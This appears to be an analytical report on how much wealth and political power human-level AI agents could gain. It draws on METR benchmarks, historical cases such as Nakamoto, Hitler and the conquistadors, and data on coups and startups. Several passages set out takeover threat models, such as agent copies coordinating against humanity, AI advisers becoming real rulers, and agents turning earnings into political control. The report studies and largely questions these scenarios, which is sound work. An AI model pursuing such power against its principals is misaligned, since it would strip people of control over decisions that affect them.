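# How much wealth and political power human-level AI agents could acquire

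## What is being estimated, and the terms used

An AI agent is a computer program, built around a trained model, that works towards a goal by choosing and carrying out its own steps, such as running code, searching the web, writing to people and paying for services. Software companies already use such agents, mostly for programming. This report estimates how much money and political power an agent could obtain if it were only as capable as an able human, and how much a million copies of it could obtain together. Some writers on AI risk think that agents without any superhuman talent could build an economy as large as the human one and eventually overpower humanity.

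The older literature is mostly about superintelligence, a mind far beyond any human one. Human-level agents need separate treatment because they face ordinary obstacles. Customers have to want what they sell, banks have to accept their money, and competitors copy whatever works. Economists, historians and lawyers know a fair amount about these obstacles, so at least some claims about how much these agents could acquire can be checked against evidence.

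### Terms

A human-level agent is an AI system that can do what a capable person can do working remotely at a computer, and no more. This excludes manual work, as well as inventions or feats of persuasion beyond any human. The agent may still work faster than a person. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than human experts do. An agent that fast is equivalent to several workers rather than one cleverer worker.

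An agent is autonomous if it chooses and carries out its own steps over weeks or months without a human directing or approving them. An agent can be highly capable without being autonomous, like a brilliant consultant who needs a client's approval for every email.

A copy is one running instance of a model. Copies share the same abilities and weaknesses, so a thousand copies are less likely than a thousand employees to include one that notices what the rest have missed. The philosopher Adam Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that it's unclear how to count AI systems, since many threads of one program might be one agent or many. He thinks the answer matters little for questions of power.

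A principal is the person or organisation that an agent acts for and that owns whatever the agent earns, so an agent that earns a million dollars for its principal owns none of that money.

### Income, wealth and control

Discussions of AI "gaining power" often conflate income, wealth and control, which need different evidence. Income is what an agent's work brings in. Wealth is what the agent can keep, spend and stop others from taking. Control is the ability to settle decisions that bind other people, such as who wins a contract or what a law requires. A trading program at a hedge fund may earn a lot but own nothing. A lottery winner has wealth but little control over other people, while a finance minister on a modest salary directs billions in public money. A test showing that agents do paid work well therefore supports a claim about income, but provides little evidence about wealth or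 control.

Bales distinguishes AI systems gaining power from humans losing it. In the literature on AI risk, power usually means whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal, which includes money. AI systems could have plenty of power in this sense without humans losing theirs. Bales separates three ways humans might lose power: AI systems could exercise illegitimate power over people, destroy people's capacity to build decent lives, or leave humanity with no influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. He concludes that the most radical losses would require extremely strong forms of AI power, and that the case for expecting those is speculative. A takeover, meaning that AI systems gain control which humans can no longer reverse, is one of these radical losses, but a rich company run by AI agents is not if the state can still tax it, sue it and close it.

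### Two arguments, and the one they came from

The argument from exceptional individuals infers that an AI could gain great wealth or power because some humans did so from small beginnings. Its best-known source is the essayist Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), which answers the objection that a single hostile AI would be just one program on one computer. The FAQ cites Hitler and Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, as lower bounds on what a superintelligence could do by persuasion or by programming. Applying these examples to human-level agents requires arguing that whatever a human did is within human ability, and so within the agent's. That seems right, at least for things a person could do from a keyboard. The most extreme human careers may well be a lower bound for a mind above all humans, but for an agent that merely equals an able person they look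 more like an upper bound, which very few able people have come anywhere near.

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published by Holden Karnofsky on his blog Cold Takes in 2022, makes the population argument, which is that human-level AIs could rival humanity because very many copies could run at once. Karnofsky assumes an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. He estimates that the computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. The copies could earn money and use it to rent hardware for more copies. He compares the result to a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation over the Internet. The argument does not require any single copy to amass a fortune like that of Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's creator. It holds that the AIs would have the advantage "if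 they coordinated against us", but Karnofsky takes that coordination as a premise and leaves the reasons for it to later posts.

Both arguments derive from a stronger one. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), from which Alexander loosely adapted his explanations, describes an AI with what Bostrom called cognitive superpowers. In Karnofsky's summary, such an AI designs better AI systems, breaks into software across the world, manipulates human psychology, quickly generates vast wealth, plans better than any human and develops weapons that overpower armies. The steps between wealth and political control hardly matter for an AI like that, since it would need neither a bank account nor a majority in parliament. Karnofsky claims that the danger remains even without the superpowers. He may be right, but each step that Bostrom's AI could skip must then be examined separately.

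### The chain of premises

Getting from a capable agent to political power takes five premises, and each of them can fail while the others hold:

1. Enough agents run. Chips, electricity and money limit how many copies can work at once, and the owners of the chips choose what the copies work on.
2. Each agent can gain a lot. Its earnings depend on what customers will pay when many other copies offer the same work.
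3. The agents can hold what they gain. A principal, a court or a thief may take it from them.
4. Wealth buys political control. Money has to turn into votes, offices or obedience, against opponents who also have money.
5. The agents act as one. Copies that serve rival principals, or pursue different aims, compete with each other as well as with people.

The argument from exceptional individuals needs only one agent, so it doesn't require large numbers or coordination. It depends entirely on how much one agent can win, keep and convert into power. The population argument requires little of each agent, but it depends on there being a great many of them and on their acting together.

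An example with invented figures shows how one small factor can limit the result. Suppose a million copies run for a year and each earns $20,000 after paying for its computing power, for a total of $20 billion. Principals collect 99% of it, leaving the agents $200 million. The copies are divided equally among twenty groups with different aims, so each group has $10 million to spend on politics, while human donors and companies are also spending. With ten times as many copies, each group would have $100 million. But if principals collect all of the income, the agents have nothing, however many copies run.

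Multiplying like this treats the premises as independent, and they probably aren't. More copies offering the same work push its price down, so a larger number in the first premise means a smaller one in the second. Money can also pay for lobbying that loosens the rules on what an agent may own, in which case a weak premise becomes more likely to hold over time.

### How near present systems are

METR's time horizon is the most widely cited measure. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives the same tasks to an AI agent, and fits a curve to the agent's chance of success at each task length. The 50% horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which that chance is 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete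 Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019; Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. In May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, reached a 50% horizon of about 16 hours, beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable. Its 80% horizon was about 4 hours, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. On a curve of METR's type, those two values imply that the odds of success equal 16 divided by the task's length in hours. A task that takes a working month of 160 hours would then have odds of one to ten, or about a 9% chance of success. This extrapolates far beyond the tasks METR has tested, so it is only a rough indication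 of how often an agent with a two-day horizon would succeed at month-long work.

Measurements on real work, most from November 2026, give a more modest picture. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed unaided 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. Naam, a critic of the METR chart, puts the 80% horizon on internal tasks at around 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests. Part of the gap between his figures and METR's comes from the units, because METR uses the time a newcomer to the task would need, and an insider may work up to ten times faster. The units can't explain all of it, since the gap for current models is 33-fold at OpenAI. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026)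 tested six models on the work of the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's reviewers heard something similar during a stay at Anthropic that ended in October, namely that research there advances mainly with AI assistance and fully autonomous contributions are still the exception. The most favourable recent verdict is from the management scholar Ethan Mollick, who in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* calls Anthropic's newest model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, and adds that most actual jobs fall outside that definition.

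The time needed to reach a horizon of one work month, or 160 hours, depends heavily on the starting point. If the horizon doubles every four months, getting there takes a little over a year from 16 hours and about three years from Naam's 16 minutes. Naam also finds that the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks has been growing much more slowly than the METR trend. The benchmark trend looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, although a systematic error in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. However, equal multiples may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculates that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for models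 than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### Why expert skill does not add up to months of unsupervised work

Part of the explanation is that models perform unevenly on tasks of similar length. METR examined the results of GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A project of several months will eventually include the kind of work the model always fails at, and running extra copies doesn't help because they fail at the same work.

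Training partly explains this. Developers improve models by rewarding successful attempts, which works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. As Newsroom America explains, the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. METR's newest tests include designing new evaluations of AI systems, which calls for judgment, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Running a firm or a political campaign consists largely of similar judgments, with results that arrive months later.

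Long tasks are difficult partly because their steps depend on one another. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand workers could share them out. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills for any single step. If an agent gets each day's work right 95% of the time and never catches a bad day, its chance of sixty good days in a row is about 5%. An agent that notices and repairs its errors can do far better, but the experience at OpenAI is discouraging. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work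 which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

Benchmarks also leave out most of what makes a long project unforgiving. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work. The tasks involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with, seldom require careful use of a limited resource, and seldom punish a mistake. A business has customers and rivals, can run out of cash, and can't be reset after a bad decision. Mollick asked Anthropic's Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make him at least $20,000 in a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas, chose a bulletin that tells equipment sales reps which park and water projects local governments are planning, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. It will take most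 of 2027 to find out whether anyone subscribes and renews.

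## People who gained great wealth or power from small beginnings

The evidence for the argument from exceptional individuals is a handful of human careers. How strongly these careers support the argument depends on what each person started with and how much of their wealth or power came from skills that an AI agent would share.

### The lower-bound argument

Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* compares a superintelligence among humans with a human among lions. A human with no tools wouldn't last long, but a superintelligence could use all of human civilisation by manipulating either people or their technology. The FAQ describes Hitler as taking over a continent through public speaking and a feel for popular hatreds, and Nakamoto as turning a design posted to an internet forum into a fortune of billions. Alexander treats these two cases as lower bounds on what a superintelligence could achieve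 through persuasion and programming.

Written out, the inference about persuasion has three steps:

1. A human used persuasion to gain control of a continent.
2. A superintelligence would persuade at least as well as any human.
3. So a superintelligence could gain at least that much control.

The conclusion follows only if persuasion alone explains Hitler's success in step 1. If Hitler also needed an army and an economic depression, a better speaker with neither might achieve less than he did. A superintelligence might make up for what it lacked some other way, but then the conclusion would need support other than the historical example.

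Step 2 fails for a human-level agent, because many people in Weimar Germany were able speakers and never governed. The argument still supports the weaker claim that gaining great wealth or power doesn't require superhuman ability, so an agent wouldn't have to surpass every human to be worth worrying about. It also matters where in the human range the agent falls. A model that matched the best living programmers could presumably write Bitcoin's software, and whether it could repeat Nakamoto's success would then depend on everything else Nakamoto had.

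### Satoshi Nakamoto

Nakamoto is the closest human match for a software agent because, as far as anyone knows, all of the work took place in text and code. The mathematician Jim Simons is a much weaker match, since his trading fund needed staff and investors. According to *Who Is Satoshi Nakamoto?*, Nakamoto sent Bitcoin's design to a cryptography mailing list on 31 October 2008, released the software in January 2009 and wrote the last known email in April 2011. Nobody has shown who Nakamoto was, or whether the name stood for one person or several. In 2024 the High Court in London ruled that the most persistent claimant, Craig Wright, was not Nakamoto. Hindustan Times' *Satoshi Nakamoto* (2026) says the cryptographer Adam Back has rejected a New York Times report that pointed to him.

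Analysts infer the size of Nakamoto's fortune from a quirk of the early Bitcoin software. Bitcoin "miners" run programs that compete to add the next block of transactions to a public ledger, and the winner receives newly created coins. The 2009 program kept a counter that rose while the program ran, and it wrote the counter's value into every block it produced. From the network's first days, one machine's counter climbs steadily for four to six days at a time before restarting. Analysts count the blocks that fit this pattern and multiply by 50 bitcoin, the reward per block at the time. Their totals range from about 600,000 to 1.17 million bitcoin, mostly depending on how strictly they treat the later months, when the pattern is messier. The highest total comes from *How much bitcoin does Satoshi own, and has any of it moved?* (2026), an audit by Bitquery, a company that sells blockchain data.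 It found that 1,023,352 of the coins had never moved by 1 September 2026, when they were worth about $79 billion. The evidence that this machine was Nakamoto's is strong but circumstantial. It consists of the pattern starting when the network did and two early payments that Nakamoto made.

At bitcoin's 2025 peak price, 1.1 million bitcoin would have been worth about $139 billion. Their owner would have ranked twelfth on the Forbes list of the world's richest people, according to *无人知晓真面目的比特币创始人* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

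Nakamoto mined the coins over about sixteen months, nearly all of that time after the public release, when anyone else could have joined in. Nakamoto also spent two years writing code, answering questions and corresponding with volunteer developers. Alexander is therefore wrong to say that Nakamoto stocked up on coins before the release and had no resources beyond the ability to post once on a forum.

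Nakamoto's fortune also depended partly on other people's restraint. In *Cooperation among an anonymous group protected Bitcoin during failures of decentralization*, Blackburn, Huber and colleagues (2022) worked out which early addresses belonged to the same owner and found that 64 miners produced most of the bitcoin created before the price reached one dollar in February 2011. Anyone who controls most of the network's computing power can spend the same coins twice. Besides Nakamoto, 28 miners had such a majority at some point, if only for an hour or so. Blackburn and colleagues found no evidence that any of them abused it, although an attack was becoming more lucrative as the price rose. A few successful attacks could have destroyed confidence in a currency that hardly anyone used yet.

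Nakamoto's fortune also depended on later buyers. When bitcoin reached one dollar, the holding was worth about $1.1 million. Nakamoto's last known email came two months later. As far as anyone can tell, Nakamoto did nothing during almost all of the holding's later growth to $79 billion.

This fortune may not be usable wealth, because nobody knows whether anyone alive still holds the keys. Nakamoto has kept almost all of the coins, though Bitquery traced 600 bitcoin that the same miner moved on a single night in May 2010. The coins make up about 5% of all bitcoin in circulation, so selling them would push the price down and shrink the fortune. They may also become possible to steal, since many of the oldest coins have visible public keys from which a powerful quantum computer could work out the private ones. 虎嗅网 reports that in March 2026 Google researchers cut their estimate of the machine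 required to under 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of earlier estimates.

A human-level agent could do nearly everything Nakamoto is known to have done. A private key is only a number, so holding bitcoin requires no passport, bank account or body. But Nakamoto presumably owned the computer and was free to choose what to work on. An agent runs on someone else's hardware, and the owner can read its files, including any key stored there. Nakamoto also launched the first successful cryptocurrency, which nobody can do again, however good their code.

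### Hitler and Napoleon

Hitler's rise depended far more on things an agent would lack. In 1919 he was a soldier on army pay, decorated for bravery, and the army had trained him as a propaganda speaker. It sent him to observe the German Workers' Party, a tiny group in Munich. He joined the party and was leading it by 1921, and it soon had its own militia. His attempt to seize power in 1923 failed within a day, but a sympathetic court treated him leniently, and he was out of prison little more than a year after the attempt.

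The Nazi Party's election results show how little Hitler's persuasion could do by itself. The party won 2.6% of the vote in the national election of May 1928 and 37.3% in July 1932. Hitler was already a famous orator in 1928, but by 1932 the Depression had put millions of Germans out of work. The party still had no majority, and President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor in January 1933 on the advice of conservatives who thought they could control him. Hitler later used the army and industry of one of the world's largest economies to conquer much of Europe.

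Hitler gave up his Austrian citizenship in 1925 and was stateless for almost seven years, so he could not stand for president. In February 1932 Nazi officials in the state of Brunswick gave him a minor government post, which automatically made him a German citizen. Allies in office could therefore remove the obstacle of legal status, at least for a human being whom the law already recognised as a person.

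Napoleon also started with modest means, but he had advantages besides talent. His family belonged to the minor Corsican nobility, and a royal scholarship paid for his military schooling. He became an artillery officer at sixteen. The Revolution then drove many aristocratic officers abroad, leaving vacancies, and he was a general at twenty-four. By 1796 he commanded an army of about 40,000 men in Italy.

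Napoleon tried persuasion when he seized power in November 1799, but it failed and he needed soldiers. When he addressed the lower house of the legislature, the deputies shouted him down and jostled him. His brother Lucien, who presided over that house, rallied the soldiers outside, and they cleared the chamber.

| Starting resource | Nakamoto | Hitler | Napoleon | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
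| Citizenship | Never disclosed, and not needed | Austrian, stateless from 1925, German from 1932 | French | None |
| Body | Never seen in public | Needed for speeches and rallies | Needed to command in the field | None |
| Office | None, apart from running the software project | None until 1932 | Army officer from sixteen | Only what a principal delegates |
| Armed force | None | A party militia from 1921 | The French army | None |
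| Movement | A few dozen miners and volunteer developers | A small party that already existed | Fellow plotters, including his brother | Would have to recruit one online |
| Skill with words, plans or code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agent could supply the items in the last row to a person who had the rest. It could write the speeches, plan the campaign and answer the party's letters, while the human gave the speeches and held the office. The human would have the power, at least formally, and could stop taking the agent's advice. Neither of these careers is an example of an adviser gradually becoming the real ruler, though that is conceivable.

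### Three expeditions that conquered far larger opponents

The best historical argument that small beginnings can lead to great power involves groups rather than individuals. Daniel Kokotajlo made it in a 2020 essay for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. He cited three European commanders of the early sixteenth century who defeated much larger opponents within a few years.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer the Aztec empire of several million people. He gathered local allies on his way to the capital, Tenochtitlan, where, according to Kokotajlo, he took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. A Spanish force twice the size of his then arrived to arrest him because his expedition was illegal, but he defeated it and absorbed the survivors. A revolt drove him out of Tenochtitlan with heavy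 losses. He returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors and won.

Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He won an audience with the emperor by promising that he came in peace, then ambushed him, held him hostage for months and murdered him. The Spaniards ruled through puppet rulers while they put down rebellions and fought one another. They did not gain complete control until 1572, forty years after they captured the emperor.

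Afonso de Albuquerque, usually commanding about a thousand Europeans, set out to control Indian Ocean trade by seizing strategic ports. Kokotajlo dates the plan to 1506 and its completion to 1513. The second date is too early, because Albuquerque took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511 but failed to take Aden in 1513 and did not secure Hormuz until 1515. This was still a remarkable result for a small kingdom on the far side of Africa, against enemies who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

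Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world despite four handicaps, including a minuscule share of the world's resources and only a modest advantage in technology and cunning. By his figures, the Aztecs fielded between 160 and 600 warriors at the siege of Tenochtitlan for every man Cortés had landed with. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's weapons and expert training would have conquered Mexico. He thinks they would have lacked the strategic and diplomatic skill that the Europeans had gained from experience of earlier conquests.

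The invaders also knew very little when they began. Cortés had heard only rumours of a rich empire and learned about its politics as he went. Finally, they were divided. Cortés fought the men sent to arrest him, Pizarro's followers had a civil war during their conquest, and Albuquerque took Malacca against the orders of a Portuguese rival.

Kokotajlo infers that an AI takeover would not require godlike technology or irresistible powers of persuasion. A moderate lead in software, propaganda and planning might be enough. He suggests imagining a war in which humans with AI advisers defeat humans without them, and the advisers somehow end up as the real rulers. He warns that his cases are suggestive but don't prove anything about AI.

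One premise of this argument doesn't hold for human-level agents. The conquistadors had an edge, however modest, whereas human-level agents are by definition no more cunning than able people, so they would need to get an edge from speed or numbers instead. A model trained on human writing does start out with far more knowledge of its opponents than Cortés had. But most of the decisive acts in these stories were physical, such as taking an emperor hostage in his own palace, and an agent that acts only through a computer can't do them.

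### The objections, and what historians say

Kokotajlo could be accused of cherry-picking three successes. He replies that three such conquests from one small region within a few decades are unlikely to be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors had few failures. He also says that he expected a third case to exist, went looking for one, and found Albuquerque, whom he had never heard of until that morning.

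This is some evidence of a pattern, but a search for successes leaves out the failures. Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander whom Cortés defeated on the coast, led about 300 men inland in Florida in 1528, and only four of them survived. Cortés's own later ventures also went badly. In a 2019 review of the historian Matthew Restall's book *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, Jorge Cañizares-Esguerra reports Restall's view that Cortés was a mediocrity before Mexico and an incompetent leader afterwards in Honduras and California. Those later failures would be surprising if his exceptional ability explained the fall of Tenochtitlan.

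One objection is that smallpox, which was new to the Americas, caused the conquest. Restall gives five causes, according to SuperSummary's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, a study guide to his 2003 book: first epidemics, then divisions among native peoples, steel swords, different customs of war and a worldwide age of imperial expansion. Kokotajlo replies that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. In Mexico, he says, smallpox arrived only after Cortés had killed the emperor and fled the city, and it struck his allies as well as his enemies. He accepts that epidemics may have helped by spreading chaos, in which case the lesson is that a modest advantage is enough in times of disruption.

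That reply works better for Mexico than for Peru, where the epidemic had killed the previous emperor and his heir, setting off the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. Arithmetic gives Kokotajlo some support, because if disease removes nine tenths of an empire's strength, an invader who faced odds of a thousand to one still faces a hundred to one, and so still needs some other advantage. But an empire that loses its ruler, its heir and many of its officials probably loses more of its ability to fight back than the number of deaths alone would suggest. The disruption in Peru was also far worse than an ordinary political crisis, so it isn't clear how often an AI could expect anything similar.

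The objection about allies is stronger. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Spaniards made up between 0.5% and 1.2% of the army that took Tenochtitlan. The archaeologist David Carballo, in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021), calls the story of 500 Spaniards toppling an empire a blatant falsehood and argues that the conquest would have been impossible without native help. The city-state of Tlaxcala, which had resisted the Aztecs for decades, supplied tens of thousands of seasoned warriors, food, shelter and knowledge of the terrain. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, reports that native people saw the war as a native civil war in which the Spaniards were important but secondary. This was hardly a fringe opinion. The reviewer in Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004) complained that earlier historians had already dissected most of the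 myths Restall attacks.

Kokotajlo agrees that the allies were crucial, and thinks this supports his argument because recruiting them took diplomatic skill. But the skill may not have been Cortés's. In Restall's account, as Cañizares-Esguerra describes it, the Tlaxcalans chose the route to the capital and initiated the massacre at Cholula, which Cortés later presented as his own pre-emptive strike. Also in this account, Montezuma let the Spaniards in as additions to his collection of curiosities and was never their prisoner, and the final siege was a war between noble native factions that the Spanish captains did not control. Kokotajlo wonders why no local ruler exploited the divisions among the Spaniards to end up in control. If Restall is right, local rulers were using the Spaniards all along, though they didn't end up in control.

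The evidence for Cortés's cunning is also weak. As Kirkus Reviews observes, most of the core story of Montezuma's submission comes from a letter Cortés wrote to the king of Spain, and he had every reason to look masterful because his expedition was illegal. According to HistoryNet, he misread his early battles, underestimated the Aztecs, overestimated his Totonac allies and was surprised when the Tlaxcalans fought him.

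Restall may go too far in the other direction. Tlaxcala started the war, but that doesn't explain how Spain, a minor partner, came to rule Mexico. Carballo suggests that the two sides understood their alliance differently. Mesoamerican empires usually taxed the places they conquered and didn't interfere in their politics, so the allies expected a new overlord rather than direct rule. Kokotajlo thinks disease may have helped the Spaniards betray their allies after the city fell, though he says he isn't sure. His essay covers this later stage least, even though it is the one that resembles his scenario of AI advisers who become rulers.

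The remaining objection is that the conquistadors had the backing of states. Kokotajlo replies that the reinforcements from home were a tiny fraction of what Spain or Portugal could have sent, so the conquistadors were in effect private groups defeating states. Restall's research supports him. Marxists Internet Archive's *Debunking Columbus* lists "the myth of the King's Army" among the myths Restall disputes, and calls the men armed entrepreneurs. But a private expedition can still benefit from a state. Cortés at least doubled his European force by absorbing troops that a Spanish governor had sent, and Kokotajlo concedes that claiming to represent a great power may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro an audience. Albuquerque followed a plan made with his king and had regular support from home.

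### What a single case can establish

A historical case can refute a claim that an outcome is impossible, because it shows that someone with certain abilities and resources achieved it under certain conditions. Even if their allies did most of the fighting, the conquistadors show that a conqueror need not begin with more power than everyone else combined. Nakamoto shows that a person can accumulate billions of dollars without a public identity.

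The same case gives almost no information about how likely the outcome was. Suppose ten million people try to make a great fortune, and each has a one-in-a-million chance. Now suppose only a hundred people try, and each has a one-in-ten chance. In both scenarios, about ten people will succeed, and the chance of at least one success is over 99.99%. Someone who reads only the winners' biographies couldn't tell the two scenarios apart, although each person's chance of success differs by a factor of 100,000. They would also need to count the failures, such as the founders who went broke and the plotters whose coups collapsed.

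Even a reliable success rate for humans would apply to agents only if they had similar resources and circumstances. An agent without an army would have worse odds than Napoleon, and one launching a cryptocurrency in 2026 would have to compete with thousands of existing ones. Making copies could improve the odds. If a million agents each had an independent one-in-a-million chance, it is more likely than not that at least one would succeed. But the attempts would not be independent if the copies shared weaknesses, and the copies would compete with one another for the same few opportunities.

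## How often such attempts succeed, and how much is owed to the person

A base rate is the share of all comparable attempts that succeed. To measure one, researchers have to track everyone who tried, as economists have done for company founders and political scientists for coups. Even a reliable base rate doesn't show how much of a success was due to the person. This matters for copied agents because a developer can copy an agent's abilities a million times, but not the circumstances that help an attempt succeed, such as an army, a loyal investor or a well-timed economic depression.

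### Founders with venture capital

Venture capital funds invest in young companies in return for part ownership. Founders of these companies accept low salaries and hope for a large payment at "exit", when the company lists on a stock exchange or another company buys it. Hall and Woodward (2010), in *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, studied what American founders received over two decades. Almost three quarters got nothing at exit. The average was $5.8 million, but a small number of very large payments, a few over a billion dollars, made up most of the total.

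A company can sell for millions and still leave its founders with nothing. In a 2008 draft of the paper, Hall and Woodward explain that venture funds usually have the right to recover a fixed sum before founders get anything, and that many sales are in effect liquidations.

Failures also tend to go unrecorded, because commercial data vendors report successes more readily than shutdowns. The draft covers 20,961 companies, nearly all those that raised venture capital in the United States between 1987 and September 2008. Of these, 2,010 had gone public, 5,331 had been acquired, 7,085 had ended worthless, and the rest had not yet reached an exit. Hall and Woodward could confirm only 3,181 of the 7,085 failures and inferred the others from five years without new funding. Counting only the confirmed failures, 30% of the companies that had reached an outcome ended worthless. The better estimate,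 which includes the inferred failures, is 49%.

This is a poor gamble for one person. Hall and Woodward calculate that a founder with ordinary aversion to risk would value it only slightly above a safe salaried job. An owner who collected the exit payments of a thousand founders would do much better, because most of the risk would average out, and would receive about $5.8 billion at the historical average. But venture funds backed fewer than a thousand new companies a year in these data, so a thousand extra startups run by agents would have roughly doubled the number that investors had to finance. The founders in these data had also already convinced investors to back them, so the success rate must be much lower among everyone who starts a company hoping to get rich.

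### Coups

The best-known count of coups, *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, by the political scientists Powell and Thyne (2011), lists 457 attempts, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. Powell and Thyne count an event only if soldiers, security officials or civilian members of the government tried openly and illegally to remove the head of the executive. When they checked earlier lists of coups against this definition, they excluded 153 cases of rebel fighting, 43 popular protests, 25 assassination attempts and 18 efforts by foreign governments or mercenaries. These are roughly the methods available to people outside the state, so the 49.7% success rate is almost no guide to an outsider's chances. Napoleon's seizure of power in 1799 would count under this definition, since he was a serving general, but Hitler's failed attempt in 1923 probably would not, because he held no office.

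Holding an office isn't enough either. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, tried to take power in 1962 and failed because he couldn't win support throughout the military. Holger Albrecht and colleagues, who compiled a dataset of coups from 1950 to 2017, find that coups by top commanders are much more likely to succeed than those by lower and middle ranks. The political scientist Naunihal Singh offers an explanation. According to *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, The Strategy Bridge's review of his book, soldiers find it hard to tell whether a coup in progress will succeed, and backing the losing side is extremely dangerous. The outcome therefore depends on how well the plotters communicate and coordinate with the rest of the security forces. A general can give orders to thousands of soldiers who already obey him, which an agent with no rank can't do.

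Plotters also choose their moment, and some never act. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a registry at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. The success rate is 54% for actual attempts and 41% with conspiracies included. The second figure is probably still too high, because nobody records the conspiracies that dissolve quietly. But some recorded plots may never have existed. Powell and Thyne exclude plots from their data partly because governments sometimes invent them to justify repression.

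These data also count short-lived coups as successes. Powell and Thyne require the plotters to hold power for at least seven days, so a junta that fell on the eighth day would count. The Soviet plotters of 1991, who removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, count as a failure. For lasting political control, the relevant figure is the share of coups that put someone securely in charge for years, which must be smaller.

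Soldiers are still the ones who carry out coups. ADF Magazine, a US military publication on African security, reports that military leaders overthrew elected governments in Guinea-Bissau and Madagascar at the end of 2025. An attempt in Benin failed after regional forces and the Nigerian air force intervened. Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and have announced substantial revisions to their data, so the exact rates may change. None of these datasets contains an attempt by an actor without rank, troops or a body.

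### What leaders contribute

It's hard to tell how much leaders contribute to good results, because good results may also help leaders stay in power. *National Leadership and Economic Growth*, an overview of this research, notes that coups are less common when the economy is growing and that American presidents are less likely to win re-election in a recession.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who had died in office of natural causes or in accidents since the Second World War. The timing of such deaths is close to random because it has little to do with the state of the economy. If leaders made no difference, growth would change no more after these deaths than at any other time. Jones and Olken found that growth did shift, most strongly in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints.

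The economists William Easterly and Steven Pennings report in *Leader Value Added* (2020) that Jones and Olken's estimate amounts to a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points of annual growth. A leader who is better than about five in six others therefore adds at least 1.5 points a year compared with an average leader. An extra 1.5 points a year would make the economy about 16% larger after ten years.

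That is a large effect for one person, but it gives limited support to the idea that a capable agent could gain power. Everyone in the study already ran a country and acted through ministries, budgets and police forces that obeyed them. The result suggests that an agent that in practice made an autocrat's decisions could change the country's course, but it provides no evidence that ability wins the office. Copying the agent wouldn't multiply the effect, because each country has only one head of government.

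Good leaders are also difficult to identify. Easterly and Pennings estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically significant. Presumably, growth varies for so many other reasons that one term in office provides too little data. A developer who wanted to reproduce the judgment of the best rulers would have trouble finding out who they were.

### What founders contribute

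*Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (Becker and Hvide, 2022) applied a similar method to companies. According to CMA Australia's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, Becker and Hvide used tax records of 73,000 Norwegian firms founded between 1999 and 2015. They defined entrepreneurs as people who held at least 10% of the firm when it began, and found about 1,500 who later died. They compared each firm's annual accounts before and after the death.

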